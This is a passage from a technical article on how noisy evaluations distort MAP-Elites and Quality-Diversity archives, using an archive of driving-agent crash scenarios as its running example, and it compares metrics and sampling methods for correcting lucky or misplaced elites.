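Suppose $n$ crashes land in the same cell, all with the same true damage score, and each recorded score is off by normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma_f$. The search keeps the highest recorded score, which on average overstates the true score by the expected maximum of $n$ draws from the noise. The table and formulas in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* put this at about $1.5\,\sigma_f$ for 10 crashes, $2.5\,\sigma_f$ for 100 and $3.2\,\sigma_f$ for 1,000. If the true score is 0.45 and $\sigma_f$ is 0.1, the archive will show about 0.60, 0.70 and 0.77. A longer search records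 a higher score for equally severe crashes because it has more chances to draw a large error.

A thousand candidates per cell is realistic when simulation is fast. On two of their tasks, Flageat and Cully ran 20 million evaluations, or about 2,000 per cell on average. A driving simulator that needs minutes per run will allow far fewer, but even ten candidates per cell give an overstatement of one and a half standard deviations.

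Statisticians call this effect the optimizer's curse, a name that goes back to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. *The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out that the naive estimate of a choice's value is too high even if the choice itself is not a bad one. In the example, all the crashes are equally severe, so the search loses nothing by picking any of them, but the team misjudges how severe they are.

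Real candidates differ, and then part of the winner's lead is genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the size of the other part for systems that propose several changes to themselves and keep the one that measures best. In slightly simplified form,

$$\text{overstatement} = (1 - h^2)\, s\, \kappa_n$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the recorded scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and $\kappa_n$ is the expected maximum for $n$ standard normal draws. Suppose that true damage varies among 100 crashes with a standard deviation of 0.1, as large as the noise. Half the variance is then real, $s$ is 0.14, and the winner's score is about 0.18 too high, compared with 0.25 when all crashes are equal.

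A recent experiment partly fits this pattern. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) compares two methods of searching for reward signals to train agents. One is random search, and the other is CMA-ES, which shifts its sampling toward whatever has scored well. Each search score came from three seeds per training task. The best CMA-ES candidate scored 0.707 and the best random-search candidate 0.610. On ten fresh seeds per task, the scores of all three CMA-ES finalists fell and those of all three random-search finalists rose. The best CMA-ES score was then 0.596 and the best random-search score 0.632. Selection on noise would explain the fall but does not predict the rise. The paper notes that the new seeds may have differed in difficulty, and it labels the winner's-curse explanation post hoc.

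### Why a lucky elite stays

When an ordinary optimizer returns a single solution with an inflated score, re-evaluating that solution afterward can correct the score. In MAP-Elites, the inflated score also harms the search while it is running, because every later candidate for that cell has to beat it.

MAP-Elites never reruns an elite, so its recorded score cannot fall. If an elite has a true damage score of 0.45 but a recorded score of 0.70, again with noise of 0.1, a newcomer with the same true score replaces it only about once in 160 tries, and one with a lower true score does so even less often. Even a clearly more severe crash, with a true score of 0.60, must be scored more than one standard deviation too high to replace the elite, so it fails about five times out of six.

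When the more severe crash does win, the cell gets a better elite, but later candidates must also beat a higher recorded value. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* calculates that if a candidate's true value is one standard deviation below the acceptance threshold and it is accepted anyway, its measurement is on average 1.53 standard deviations too high. The new elite would be recorded in the archive at about 0.75. Flageat and colleagues describe how this escalates, as only luckier and luckier candidates can enter, until the recorded fitness values are no longer realistic.

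A grid also compares an elite only with candidates that land in its own cell, so an elite in a cell that candidates rarely reach may never be challenged. Calamita and colleagues use an algorithm without a grid that re-ranks its whole collection at every update, so a new arrival anywhere can push out an old entry. Re-ranking alone would not solve the problem, though, because it relies on the same recorded scores.

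Because of this, a longer search can leave a worse archive. Justesen, Risi and Mouret (2019), in *MAP-Elites for Noisy Domains by Adaptive Sampling*, used a standard mathematical test function with noise in both fitness and descriptor, then moved each elite to its true cell with its true fitness. With a fixed number of runs per candidate, the number of filled cells and their total quality declined as the search went on and unstable candidates took over. Averaging over several runs slowed the decline but did not prevent it. On a simulated two-legged walker, the decline was apparent only when each candidate was run only once, and they did not repeat that experiment.

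*Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It analyzes simple search algorithms on LeadingOnes, a test problem that scores a string of bits by the number of ones before the first zero. Algorithms that never re-evaluated the current best did much better than those that re-evaluated it in every round. They did better because a candidate accepted on a wrong score is usually close to one that truly deserves that score, which the search can then find. With re-evaluation, an unlucky rerun can also make the current best look bad, so that a worse candidate replaces it.

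This is a fair warning against rerunning elites carelessly, but the argument applies only in part to an archive of failures. It depends on the search being able to reach a nearby candidate whose true score matches the inflated one, and in a grid that candidate must also fall in the same cell. If a moderate crash wrongly holds the cell for fast, glancing crashes, there may be no real crash of that type with such a high score. The LeadingOnes analysis also concerns whether the search reaches the optimum, while a safety team needs to know whether each recorded value is true.

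Flageat and Cully tested a method that reruns elites to refine their fitness but leaves them in the cell where they first landed, and it did worse than plain MAP-Elites. Elites with high true fitness but in the wrong cell blocked that cell permanently, because new candidates with lucky evaluations could no longer beat them. Later methods therefore let elites move between cells.

### Erratic candidates in rare cells

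So far every candidate has had the same amount of noise. When some are noisier than others, the search favors the noisier ones. Engebraaten and colleagues point out that a candidate with a low average and a wide spread can beat one with a higher average and a narrow spread. Suppose crash A averages a damage score of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and crash B averages 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the search tries 20 near-copies of each, the best recorded score will be about 0.59 for A and 0.68 for B, so B takes the cell even though it is usually the milder crash.

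A wide spread in the descriptor is a separate advantage that does not depend on fitness. Suppose two crashes both have an average impact speed of 0.70. The chance that a run lands in the cells for speeds of 0.9 to 1.0 is about 1 in 30,000 if the speed has a standard deviation of 0.05, but 1 in 15 if the standard deviation is 0.15. Twenty candidates with the wider spread have a three-in-four chance of placing at least one entry in those cells. If the cell it lands in is still empty, a single run is enough to fill it.

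Hard-to-reach cells would collect misplaced entries even if all candidates were equally noisy, because few candidates belong in them. With cells two standard deviations wide, and on the speed axis alone, a crash stays in its own cell 61% of the time and lands in the next one up 19% of the time. Suppose ten crashes belong in the 0.8 to 0.9 band for each one that belongs in the top band above it. The top band then receives 1.9 crashes from the band below for every 0.61 that belong there, so about three-quarters of its arrivals are misplaced. These errors also occur in well-populated parts of the grid, but genuine candidates arrive often there and compete for the cell.

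Engebraaten and colleagues saw signs of this in their swarm archive. They ran selected controllers 1,000 times each and compared each controller's usual behavior with the one recorded in the archive. For elites at the edge of the archive, the recorded behavior was often extreme for that controller. Fitness depended only on the controller's settings, so lucky scores cannot explain the pattern. They suggest that MAP-Elites may be biased toward candidates with high variance. The pattern is good evidence that lucky descriptors fill the edge cells, but weaker evidence for the bias toward variance, because equally noisy candidates landing in edge cells by chance would produce much the same pattern.

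This is awkward for a failure search because the cells at the edge hold the failures that look rare or extreme, such as a nearly central impact at top speed. An engineer is likely to open these entries first, and they are the least likely to behave as recorded. An erratic entry may still record a real crash. If the agent braked late on that run, the crash happened, and the only mistake is to treat it as the scenario's normal outcome. If the speed reading was wrong, however, no crash like the one recorded took place.

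### One misplaced crash over 160 iterations

The crash from the running example can show how these effects combine. Its five runs averaged an impact speed of 0.52 and a damage score of 0.47, but the search used only the run with values of 0.62 and 0.71. We assume noise of 0.05 in speed and 0.1 in damage, and trace the example along the speed axis.

1. **Iteration 1.** The search stores the crash in the cell for speeds of 0.6 to 0.7.
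2. **Iteration 40.** A genuinely fast crash arrives, with an expected speed of 0.65 and an expected damage score of 0.60. Its run gives 0.66 and 0.63. It is in the right cell and is truly more severe than the elite, but 0.63 is less than 0.71, so the search discards it. It had about a 14% chance of scoring high enough.
3. **Iteration 75.** The search draws the misplaced crash as a parent and shifts the cut-in slightly. The child behaves much like its parent, so its expected speed is also near 0.52. It has a 60% chance of landing in the 0.5 to 0.6 cell, a 34% chance of landing one cell lower, and only a 5% chance of landing where its parent is stored. It comes out at 0.54 with a damage score of 0.45 and loses to the elite there. This result is evidence that the parent is in the wrong place, but MAP-Elites has no step that uses it.
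4. **Iteration 110.** The search draws the same parent again. The cell above, for speeds of 0.7 to 0.8, is still empty, and a parent in the 0.6 to 0.7 cell should be a good starting point for filling it. A close copy of the fast crash from iteration 40 would have had a 16% chance of landing there. A close copy of the misplaced one has a chance of about 1 in 6,000.
5. **Iteration 160.** Another child of the misplaced crash has an unusually hard impact, with a speed of 0.61 and a damage score of 0.74, and replaces its parent. The two pieces of luck tend to come together, because a faster impact also does more damage. The next genuine crash with an expected damage score of 0.60 will have only an 8% chance of taking the cell.

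At this point the archive shows a fast crash with a damage score of 0.74, and the cell above it is empty. The scenario stored as the fast crash usually produces a moderate one, and the truly fast scenario that the search simulated at iteration 40 is gone.

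## Measuring an archive by running its contents again

The values stored in an archive cannot show which entries are misplaced, since they are the same values that put the entries there. To find out, researchers run every elite again many times and build a second archive from the results. They call the archive that the search returned the illusory archive and the rebuilt one the corrected archive. Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Bet on Luck Alone*, build it in essentially these steps:

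1. Run each elite $M$ more times.
2. Average its fitness over those runs, and average each number in its descriptor separately.
3. Take an empty grid and put each elite in the cell that contains its average descriptor.
4. If several elites land in the same cell, keep the one with the highest average fitness.

The corrected archive can only contain candidates that the search kept, so it cannot bring back any that the search wrongly discarded.

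### From the mean of 50 runs to the median of 512

Early studies took the mean of 50 reruns. Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully (2022), in *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains*, still did so for their walking robots. Flageat and Cully considered 50 arbitrary and tested it. They built ten MAP-Elites archives for each of four robot tasks and ran every elite 16,384 times to get a reference value. Two separate sets of 16,384 runs agreed almost exactly, so the reference was good enough. They then checked how close estimates from fewer runs came to the reference, starting from 16 runs. The error hardly fell beyond 512 runs, so they chose 512.

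They also replaced the mean with the median because of a theoretical result, although their own test showed no major difference between the two. Doerr and Sutton (2019), in *When resampling to cope with noise, use median, not mean*, proved that when noise is usually small, rerunning a candidate and taking the median recovers the undisturbed fitness with high probability, and the number of runs needed grows only logarithmically. In two standard situations, a search that uses the mean cannot solve the problem efficiently even with more runs.

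That is a good argument for using the median during a search, but a weaker one for using it to measure a finished archive. The Uncertain Quality-Diversity objective is defined with expected values, which are means, and the median differs from the mean when the results are skewed. *Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity* (Flageat, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2024) avoids this mismatch by letting any estimator replace the expected value in the objective. With normal noise the mean and median agree, but the median needs about 1.6 times as many runs for the same precision. The lack of difference in Flageat and Cully's test is also less informative than it looks, because two of their four tasks had Gaussian noise.

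The median of 512 runs has since become common, but Grillotti and colleagues used the mean of 1,024. In the Extract-QD paper, Flageat and colleagues used the median of 512 wherever they could not read the true values directly from the task.

None of these studies counts the reruns toward the search budget. Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully explain that the algorithms have no access to the reruns, so the reruns cannot improve the archive. The reruns only measure what each algorithm achieved within that budget.

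This makes sense for comparing algorithms on fast simulators, but runs take much longer for a team testing a driving agent. For the full 100-cell crash archive, 512 reruns per elite at five minutes each would take 178 days on one machine, against 17 days for 50 reruns per elite. If impact speed varies with a standard deviation of 0.05 and cells are 0.1 wide, the mean of 50 runs puts about 6% of crashes in the wrong speed interval, compared with about 2% for the median of 512. Fifty is probably enough here. The team can also reasonably use the reruns to decide where to search next, but they then become part of the search, and the team needs fresh runs to measure the result.

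### A drone-swarm archive that lost three-quarters of its entries

Engebraaten and colleagues ran an especially clear experiment of this kind, because only the descriptor was noisy. They used MAP-Elites to collect controllers for a swarm of simulated drones that had to watch an area, form a communication network and locate a radio transmitter at the same time. Each controller is a list of 32 numbers. The 29 that have any effect set how strongly each drone moves toward or away from its six nearest neighbors, the least visited square next to it and the estimated position of the transmitter.

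The descriptor has one number per job. These are the median number of visits to each square of the area, the area covered by the largest connected group of drones, and the variance of the position estimates for the transmitter. The axes have 10, 100 and 10 divisions, which gives 10,000 cells. Fitness rewards gentle motion, which saves battery:

$$f = \frac{1}{\lVert \mathbf{t} \rVert + \lVert \mathbf{k} \rVert}$$

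Here $\mathbf{k}$ and $\mathbf{t}$ are the parts of the controller that set how hard the drones accelerate toward or away from things. The formula needs no simulation, so rerunning a controller always gives the same fitness and can change only its cell.

The team built one archive with a single simulation per controller, one with the average of 5 simulations and one with the average of 10. They then ran every stored controller 20, 50 or 100 more times and refiled it. The table gives the number of entries, with the share of the original archive in brackets.

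| | 1 run per controller | 5 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive as the search returned it | 2,937 | 1,957 | 1,841 |
| After 20 reruns each | 823 (28.0%) | 857 (43.8%) | 859 (46.7%) |
| After 50 reruns each | 744 (25.3%) | 759 (38.8%) | 800 (43.4%) |
| After 100 reruns each | 700 (23.8%) | 724 (37.0%) | 743 (40.4%) |

The corrected archives are almost the same size, at 700, 724 and 743 entries, although the percentage is far higher with ten runs per controller than with one. The percentage rises mainly because the uncorrected archive was smaller with more runs. The extra simulation kept out entries that would not have lasted, and added at most 6% to the number of cells that the swarm can really fill. Even that gain may be due to chance, since the size of the uncorrected archive had a standard deviation of about 100 entries across eight separate searches with five runs per controller.

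The number of simulations differs much more. The search tested 40,000 controllers, so running each one ten times would take 400,000 simulations. A single-run search followed by 20 reruns of every entry takes about 99,000. For a failure archive, though, a team also has to count the hours engineers spend on entries that turn out to be wrong.

More reruns also left fewer entries, probably because the single-run archive contained many near-copies of the same controllers, which noise had scattered over several cells. Some of that scatter remains with 20 reruns, but with 100 the copies fall closer together and compete for one cell. The count was still falling between 50 and 100 reruns, so the true number of distinct behaviors is probably somewhat below 700.

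Engebraaten and colleagues ran one controller 1,000 times, and its behavior varied enough between runs to move it from one cell to another. They believe this movement is the main reason the archives shrank. The network axis may have contributed most, because it has ten times as many cell borders as the other two.

The loss of 2,237 entries reflects both misplacement and duplication, which cannot be separated using the table. When two controllers land in the same cell after the reruns, one is removed, even if it was in that cell originally. A misplaced controller is kept if its new cell is free. The 23.8% is therefore not the share of controllers that were in the right cell.

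### QD-Score loss

A count of entries also ignores how much their fitness changed. Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully introduced a measure that includes it, the QD-Score loss. It is the share of the archive's QD-Score that disappears on correction:

$$\text{QD-Score loss} = \frac{Q_{\text{illusory}} - Q_{\text{corrected}}}{Q_{\text{illusory}}}$$

Take an invented archive of four crashes that differ in impact speed and all have a similar sideways offset.

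| Crash | Stored in speed cell | Recorded damage | Mean speed in reruns | Mean damage in reruns | Cell after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4–0.5 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.4–0.5 |
| B | 0.5–0.6 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.44 | none (loses to C) |
| C | 0.6–0.7 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.5–0.6 |
| D | 0.9–1.0 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.7–0.8 |

The recorded damage scores add up to 2.50. After correction, A, C and D remain, with a total of 1.50, so the loss is 1.00, or 40%. Overstated damage accounts for 0.56 of the loss, and the removal of B accounts for the other 0.44.

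The correction removes only crash B, which was in the right cell with nearly the right score. C and D stay in the archive, although both were in the wrong cell. The archive keeps 75% of its entries, but only half of the original entries were in the right cell.

The loss also depends on which fitness value counts as zero. Many robot tasks have negative fitness values, so Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully first subtract the lowest fitness from every entry. If the crash team subtracted 0.40 from each damage score, the totals would be 0.90 and 0.30, and the loss would rise from 40% to 67% for the same crashes. Losses from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

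A low loss does not make an archive good, either. An archive with only one mild, accurately recorded crash has no loss. Flageat and Cully found that even random search had a lower loss than MAP-Elites on three of their four tasks.

### The Reproducibility-Score

The QD-Score loss compares averages, so it cannot show how much an elite varies from run to run. Flageat and Cully proposed the Reproducibility-Score for this. They take the variance $v_i$ of an elite's descriptor over its reruns and divide it by $v^{\max}$, the largest variance observed in that cell. The score is

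$$\sum_{i} \left(1 - \frac{v_i}{v^{\max}_{\text{cell}_i}}\right)$$

In *Benchmark tasks for Quality-Diversity applied to Uncertain domains*, Flageat, Grillotti and Cully (2023) specify that the sum runs over the corrected archive. The division by cell accounts for some kinds of behavior varying more than others. If every very fast crash is erratic, a fast crash should not count as unreliable just because slow ones vary less.

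For the three crashes that survive the correction, with variance measured on the speed axis only, the calculation could look like this:

| Crash | Variance in reruns | Largest variance seen in its cell | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0009 | 0.0036 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.0025 | 0.0050 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.0144 | 0.0160 | 0.10 |

The Reproducibility-Score is 1.35 out of a possible 3.

The largest variance in a cell must be taken across several archives, because a single corrected archive holds only one elite per cell. That elite's variance would be the largest by default, and every contribution would be zero. Flageat and Cully took the maximum over all their repeated searches with every algorithm. An archive's score therefore depends on which other archives are in the comparison. Suppose another search finds a more erratic crash in D's cell, with a variance of 0.0576. D's contribution rises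 from 0.10 to 0.75 and the total from 1.35 to 2.00, although D's own variance is unchanged.

The sum also favors larger archives, so ten unsteady entries that contribute 0.2 each score higher than two steady ones that contribute 0.9 each. Flageat and Cully chose a sum to avoid penalizing searches that find more, but they suspect that in their own results it gave a smaller, steadier archive a similar score to larger, less steady ones. For the crash team, the standard deviation of each crash's impact speed would be more useful than the sum.

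### What an average hides

All these measures reduce an elite's behavior to a typical value, and the Reproducibility-Score adds only a spread around it. That works if the runs cluster around one point, but failures often have several distinct outcomes. Suppose the second car cuts in ahead of the agent in 40% of runs, causing an impact at speed 0.9, and cuts in behind it in the other 60%, causing an impact at speed 0.4. The mean is 0.6, a speed that no run produces. The median is 0.4, which does occur, but using it removes the severe crash from the archive.

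With two descriptor axes, the median can also be a point that no run produces, because researchers take it on each axis separately. If a scenario has three equally likely outcomes, with speeds and offsets of (0.2, 0.5), (0.5, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1), the median is (0.5, 0.5), which is not one of the outcomes. Flageat and Cully warn of this problem. They mention the geometric median, which treats the axes together, as an alternative, but decided it would slow the reruns too much.

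Benchmark tasks by Flageat and colleagues show that averaging can make results worse. They gave a simulated robot arm noise with a common outcome and a rare, distant one. MAP-Elites then did worse with 30 runs per candidate than with one, whether the noise affected fitness or the descriptor. If the rare outcome has a 5% chance, a single run gives the common outcome 95% of the time, but a set of 30 runs includes at least one rare outcome 79% of the time. On a fine grid, one rare outcome can move the average descriptor by several cells.

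Runs without a failure cause a different error. Flageat and colleagues give the example of a robot controller that walks in only 1% of runs but stays in the archive because it walked in the run used to evaluate it. Reruns expose this controller because its average fitness falls sharply. In a crash archive, though, the result depends on how the team treats runs without a crash. If they count as zero damage, a scenario that causes a serious crash in 40% of runs has a median damage of zero and looks harmless in the corrected archive. If the team drops them because they have no impact speed, a scenario that crashes once in 50 runs gets its cell and damage score from about ten of its 512 reruns. The corrected archive then shows it the same way as a scenario that crashes every time.

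### Recurrence rate and cell consistency

An engineer who opens an archived failure wants to know whether it will happen again, and whether it will be the same kind of failure. Counting answers both questions more directly than averaging. For a candidate $i$ with $M$ fresh reruns:

$$\text{recurrence rate} = \frac{\text{reruns in which the failure occurs}}{M}$$

$$\text{cell consistency} = \frac{\text{reruns whose descriptor falls in the cell where } i \text{ is stored}}{M}$$

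The recurrence rate depends on how failure is defined, for example as any contact or as a damage score above 0.5. A run without a crash has no descriptor, so it counts as a miss in the cell consistency. If any contact counts as a failure, the cell consistency therefore cannot exceed the recurrence rate, and the cell consistency divided by the recurrence rate is the share of crashes that are of the archived kind.

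Suppose the team reruns three more crashes 20 times each.

| Crash | Runs with a crash | Runs in the stored cell | Recurrence rate | Cell consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 20 | 18 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| F | 20 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

E, F and G could all have the same mean speed and mean damage over the runs that end in a crash. A corrected archive that drops the other runs would then describe them identically, even though E is a dependable test case, F is a real danger that takes several forms, and G is a rare crash that looks the same both times it occurs. Twenty reruns give only rough estimates, and a rare failure like G needs more reruns.

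Cell consistency has a precedent in the work of Grillotti and colleagues, who estimate the probability that each elite lands in its cell and add up these probabilities over the archive. The probabilities can be low. For a simulated four-legged robot, MAP-Elites reached a corrected QD-Score of about 118, while the probabilities added up to about 13. Because fitness is scaled so that each elite contributes at most 1 to the QD-Score, the archive held at least 118 elites. On average, an elite therefore landed in its cell in at most about 11% of runs. The same calculation gives at most 30% for a two-legged walker and 63% for a robot arm.

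Those percentages are for the cell that contains the elite's mean descriptor, after correction. For a failure report, the cell in which the search stored the failure also matters, because that is the claim being tested. In the running example, the four reruns had impact speeds of 0.48, 0.51, 0.47 and 0.52. None fell in the stored cell of 0.6 to 0.7, so the cell consistency is 0, while two fell in the cell that contains the mean. The agent crashed every time, so the recurrence rate is 1.

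The run that put the failure in the archive does not belong in the count of failures or the count of runs. The search kept that run because it failed, so including it inflates the measured failure rate. A crash that almost never recurs would still have a measured failure rate of at least 10% if the team counted the original run with nine reruns.

The reruns should also change nothing in the test except the seed. Flageat, Janmohamed and colleagues distinguish reproducibility, which concerns repeated runs under the same conditions, from robustness, which concerns conditions that the search never included. A crash that disappears when the road is made more slippery is not robust to that change, but it may still recur every time on the original road.

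## Dividing a limited number of runs among candidates

Rerunning a finished archive exposes misplaced crashes, but the search has already discarded the crashes they displaced. To avoid losing those crashes, the search has to rerun candidates before it ends, and each rerun uses a run that could have tested a new candidate. The methods below differ in which candidates they rerun, when they rerun them, and what they do with an elite whose new results place it in another cell.

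### Fixed sampling and the equal-budget rule

Researchers compare these methods by giving each one the same number of runs per generation, a rule Flageat and Cully introduced in 2023. A generation is one batch of new candidates plus any reruns. In the Extract-QD paper, Flageat and colleagues use 1,024 runs per generation. Plain MAP-Elites uses them to test 1,024 new candidates once each. Fixed sampling runs every new candidate a set number of times, averages the results and files the candidate by the usual MAP-Elites rule. At 32 runs each, it can test only 32 candidates per generation.

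The table shows how this exchange would affect the crash archive, where the noise on each descriptor axis is half the width of a cell. It uses the placement formula given earlier and ignores competition for cells.

| Runs per candidate | New candidates per 1,024 runs | Share in the right cell | Number in the right cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 37% | 380 |
| 4 | 256 | 64% | 164 |
| 16 | 64 | 81% | 52 |
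| 32 | 32 | 86% | 28 |

Running each candidate once puts 380 crashes in the right cell, by far the most, but the search cannot distinguish them from the misplaced ones. With 32 runs per candidate, most placements are right, but there are few of them.

Scores follow the same pattern. If the damage score has noise of 0.1 and each of 100 equally severe crashes is run once, the best score is about 0.25 too high, as calculated earlier. With 32 runs per crash, the same budget covers only three crashes, but the best score among them is only about 0.015 too high.

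Fixed sampling can also hold back exploration. Flageat and colleagues note that it overlooks fragile candidates that could have served as intermediate steps. For example, an erratic walking controller may reach a new cell in one run out of ten. Plain MAP-Elites sometimes stores it there. It would be a bad entry in a finished archive, but during the search it can be mutated, and one of its offspring may reach that cell reliably. Averaging over 32 runs instead places the controller in a more ordinary cell, where it probably loses to a better elite.

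Fixed sampling never reruns an elite after storing it, so an elite that is still in the wrong cell after 32 runs stays there until a candidate with a better score replaces it.

### Adaptive sampling

Justesen and colleagues started from the idea that rough estimates are good enough early in a search and precise ones matter later. Their method reruns candidates only when a comparison calls for it. When the descriptor is noisy, it works as follows:

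1. Run the newcomer once and find the cell for its average descriptor.
2. If that cell is empty, store the newcomer there.
3. If the newcomer's average fitness is below the elite's, run the elite once more. If the elite's average descriptor now lies in another cell, remove it and send it through the same procedure, with its earlier runs still counting.
4. Discard the newcomer if it still looks worse, but only once more than half of its visits have been to this cell.
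5. If the newcomer looks better, keep running it until it has as many runs as the elite. If it is still ahead, it takes the cell.

In the running example, plain MAP-Elites discards the genuinely fast crash, which scores 0.63, because the misplaced elite holds the cell with 0.71. This error lasts for all 160 iterations. Adaptive sampling would rerun the elite. Suppose one rerun gives a speed of 0.48 and a damage score of 0.40, as in the second row of the earlier table. The elite's averages fall to 0.55 and about 0.56, so it moves to the cell below. The fast crash then gets another run and takes the vacant cell if its average speed still belongs there.

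Justesen and colleagues call such an elite a drifting elite. When it moves out, it would leave its cell empty, so they store the ten best candidates in each cell and promote the next best. Storing ten worked better than storing one, and storing 100 made no further difference.

Adaptive sampling gave mixed results. On a mathematical test function with noise only in the fitness, it reached a higher total quality than fixed sampling with 1, 10 or 100 runs. When the descriptor was noisy too, 100 fixed runs seemed best. On the two-legged walker, with only one search per method, ten fixed runs came first and adaptive sampling second. The paper concludes that the growth in the number of runs still needs better control.

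Every rejection uses at least two runs, one for the newcomer and one for the elite. Once most newcomers lose, at least half the budget therefore goes to rejections, which test nothing new except the losing newcomer. An elite that has survived 60 challenges has been run at least 60 times, and a newcomer with a better crash needs as many runs to replace it.

Adaptive sampling is also slow on parallel hardware, because the result of one run determines which candidate to run next. Flageat and Cully (2023) therefore proposed Parallel-Adaptive-sampling, which adapts the method to large batches of simultaneous runs. The Extract-QD paper describes one way to batch the work, in which newcomers that still need runs wait in a buffer and each generation draws candidates from both the buffer and the grid. This allows more runs at once, but the number needed still changes from one generation to the next.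 With $b$ new candidates per generation and $d$ stored in each cell, there can be up to $b + bd$ reruns, or 900 for 100 new crashes and a depth of eight.

### Deep-Grid: neighbors in place of reruns

Deep-Grid never reruns anything. Flageat and Cully proposed it in 2020 for tasks where each run is expensive. It stores up to 50 candidates in every cell and relies on their offspring to show which of them belong there:

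1. Choose a cell at random, then choose a parent within it with probability proportional to its recorded fitness.
2. Mutate the parent slightly and run the offspring once.
3. Put the offspring in the cell where its run landed, whatever its fitness.
4. If that cell is full, delete one of its candidates at random to make room.

A high score therefore gives a candidate more offspring but does not protect it from removal. In a full cell of 50 candidates, any candidate has an even chance of having been removed after 34 arrivals.

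Suppose the misplaced crash and the fast crash share the cell for speeds of 0.6 to 0.7, with scores of 0.71 and 0.63. The search picks the misplaced crash as a parent 53% of the time, but only 5% of its near-copies land back in that cell, compared with 68% for the fast crash. The fast crash therefore produces about twelve times as many near-copies in the cell, and they gradually fill it. The search never moves the misplaced crash to its proper cell, but it does place near-copies of that crash there.

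This works only if a candidate's offspring land in its own cell clearly more often than its neighbors' offspring do. When a cell is two standard deviations of the noise wide, 68% of the copies of a crash at its center land in it along one axis, as do 16% of the copies of a crash at the center of the next cell. When the noise is so large that a cell is only half a standard deviation wide, the figures are 20% and 17%, which leaves Deep-Grid almost no difference to select on.

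It also needs small mutations to produce small changes in behavior. In traffic, a cut-in 0.1 seconds earlier can put the second car ahead of the agent instead of behind it, and the two crashes then provide little information about each other.

In the 2020 experiments, Deep-Grid had the best results on all three tasks and placed about 80% of cells correctly, against less than 20% for plain MAP-Elites. Adaptive sampling with drifting elites did about as well as giving every candidate a fixed 50 runs, and reached that level sooner. The comparison favored Deep-Grid in two ways. Flageat and Cully tuned its mutation rate separately, to 5%, and kept 10% for the other methods. They also measured each cell by drawing candidates from it 50 times and averaging the results. For Deep-Grid, those draws came from up to 50 different candidates. If half of them belong one cell to the left and half one cell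 to the right, their average lies in the middle and the cell counts as correct. An engineer needs one scenario that crashes as described, and a correct average does not guarantee that the cell contains one.

### Archive-sampling

In each generation, archive-sampling, another method from Flageat and Cully's 2023 paper, takes all stored candidates out of the archive, including the runners-up in each cell, and reruns them alongside the new ones. It then files all of them in the grid by their updated estimates. An elite whose average has moved to a different cell competes there, and a runner-up can take over its old cell.

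Lucky scores do not last long under this scheme. A crash that survives for 100 generations has been run more than 100 times, so its cell and severity are well known by then. The method is also easy to parallelize, because the candidates to run are fixed before each generation starts.

With $C$ full cells and $d$ candidates in each, Archive-sampling needs $Cd$ reruns every generation before it tests anything new. In the Extract-QD experiments, $d$ was 2, so a full grid of 256 cells needs 512 reruns, half of the 1,024 available. A full grid of 1,024 cells would need 2,048, twice the number available, so Flageat and colleagues could not run Archive-sampling on the two tasks with grids of that size. Reducing $d$ to 1 would not help much, since a full archive would still leave no runs for new candidates.

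The crash archive has only 100 cells, but 200 reruns at five minutes each take about 17 hours on one machine. Most of that time would be spent rerunning crashes whose cell is already clear.

### Extract-MAP-Elites

Extract-MAP-Elites, which Flageat and colleagues introduced in the Extract-QD paper, sets the number of reruns by the budget instead of the archive. It reserves a quarter of each generation's runs for candidates already in the archive, and stores up to eight per cell:

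1. Take some stored candidates out of the archive. The choice is random but strongly favors those ranked highest in their cells.
2. Move the candidates below them up to fill the gaps.
3. Create new candidates by mutating top elites, as in plain MAP-Elites.
4. Run the extracted and the new candidates together.
5. Add each new result to that candidate's list of earlier results and update its estimates.
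6. File all of them by the same rules. An extracted elite has no claim to its old cell, so if its average has moved, it enters the new one or drops out.

With 128 runs per generation, 32 are reruns and 96 go to new candidates.

The chance of extraction falls exponentially with rank. If each rank were half as likely as the one above it, the top elite in a full cell of eight would get about half of that cell's reruns, compared with 22% if the weights fell in equal steps. A steep fall lets the search keep many lower-ranked candidates while using few reruns on them, since only the top candidate in each cell appears in the final archive.

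Archive-sampling gives the lowest runner-up as many reruns as the elite. Adaptive sampling reruns an elite only when a new candidate competes for its cell, so a lucky elite in a cell that candidates rarely reach can go unchecked. Extract-MAP-Elites can pick any elite to rerun, including those at the edge of the grid, where misplaced entries tend to collect. It picks at random, though, and favoring elites with few runs would probably find errors sooner.

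The Extract-QD framework treats all these methods as one loop with interchangeable parts: the number of first runs, the number of candidates stored per cell and their ranking, the choice of parents, the mutation, and the choice of candidates to rerun. The table shows the settings from the 2025 experiments. The last column follows from those settings, assuming a full archive.

| Method | First runs | Stored per cell | What it reruns | New candidates per 1,024 runs |
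|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 1 | 1 | nothing | 1,024 |
| Fixed sampling | 32 | 1 | nothing after the first 32 runs | 32 |
| Adaptive sampling | 1 | 8 | challenged elites and undecided newcomers | varies |
| Deep-Grid | 1 | 32 | nothing | 1,024 |
| Archive-sampling | 2 | 2 | everything stored | 256 with 256 cells, none with 1,024 |
| Extract-MAP-Elites | 2 | 8 | a quarter of all runs, mostly on top elites | 384 |

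The figure for Extract-MAP-Elites would be 768 with one first run, which is what the paper's own example with 128 runs assumes.

### The 2023 and 2025 benchmarks

In their 2023 benchmark, Flageat and Cully ran each method ten times on four robot tasks: Arm, the six-legged Hexapod, the two-legged Walker and the four-legged Ant. Deep-Grid and the new sampling methods did well. According to the Extract-QD paper's review of earlier work, Archive-sampling also significantly outperformed fixed sampling.

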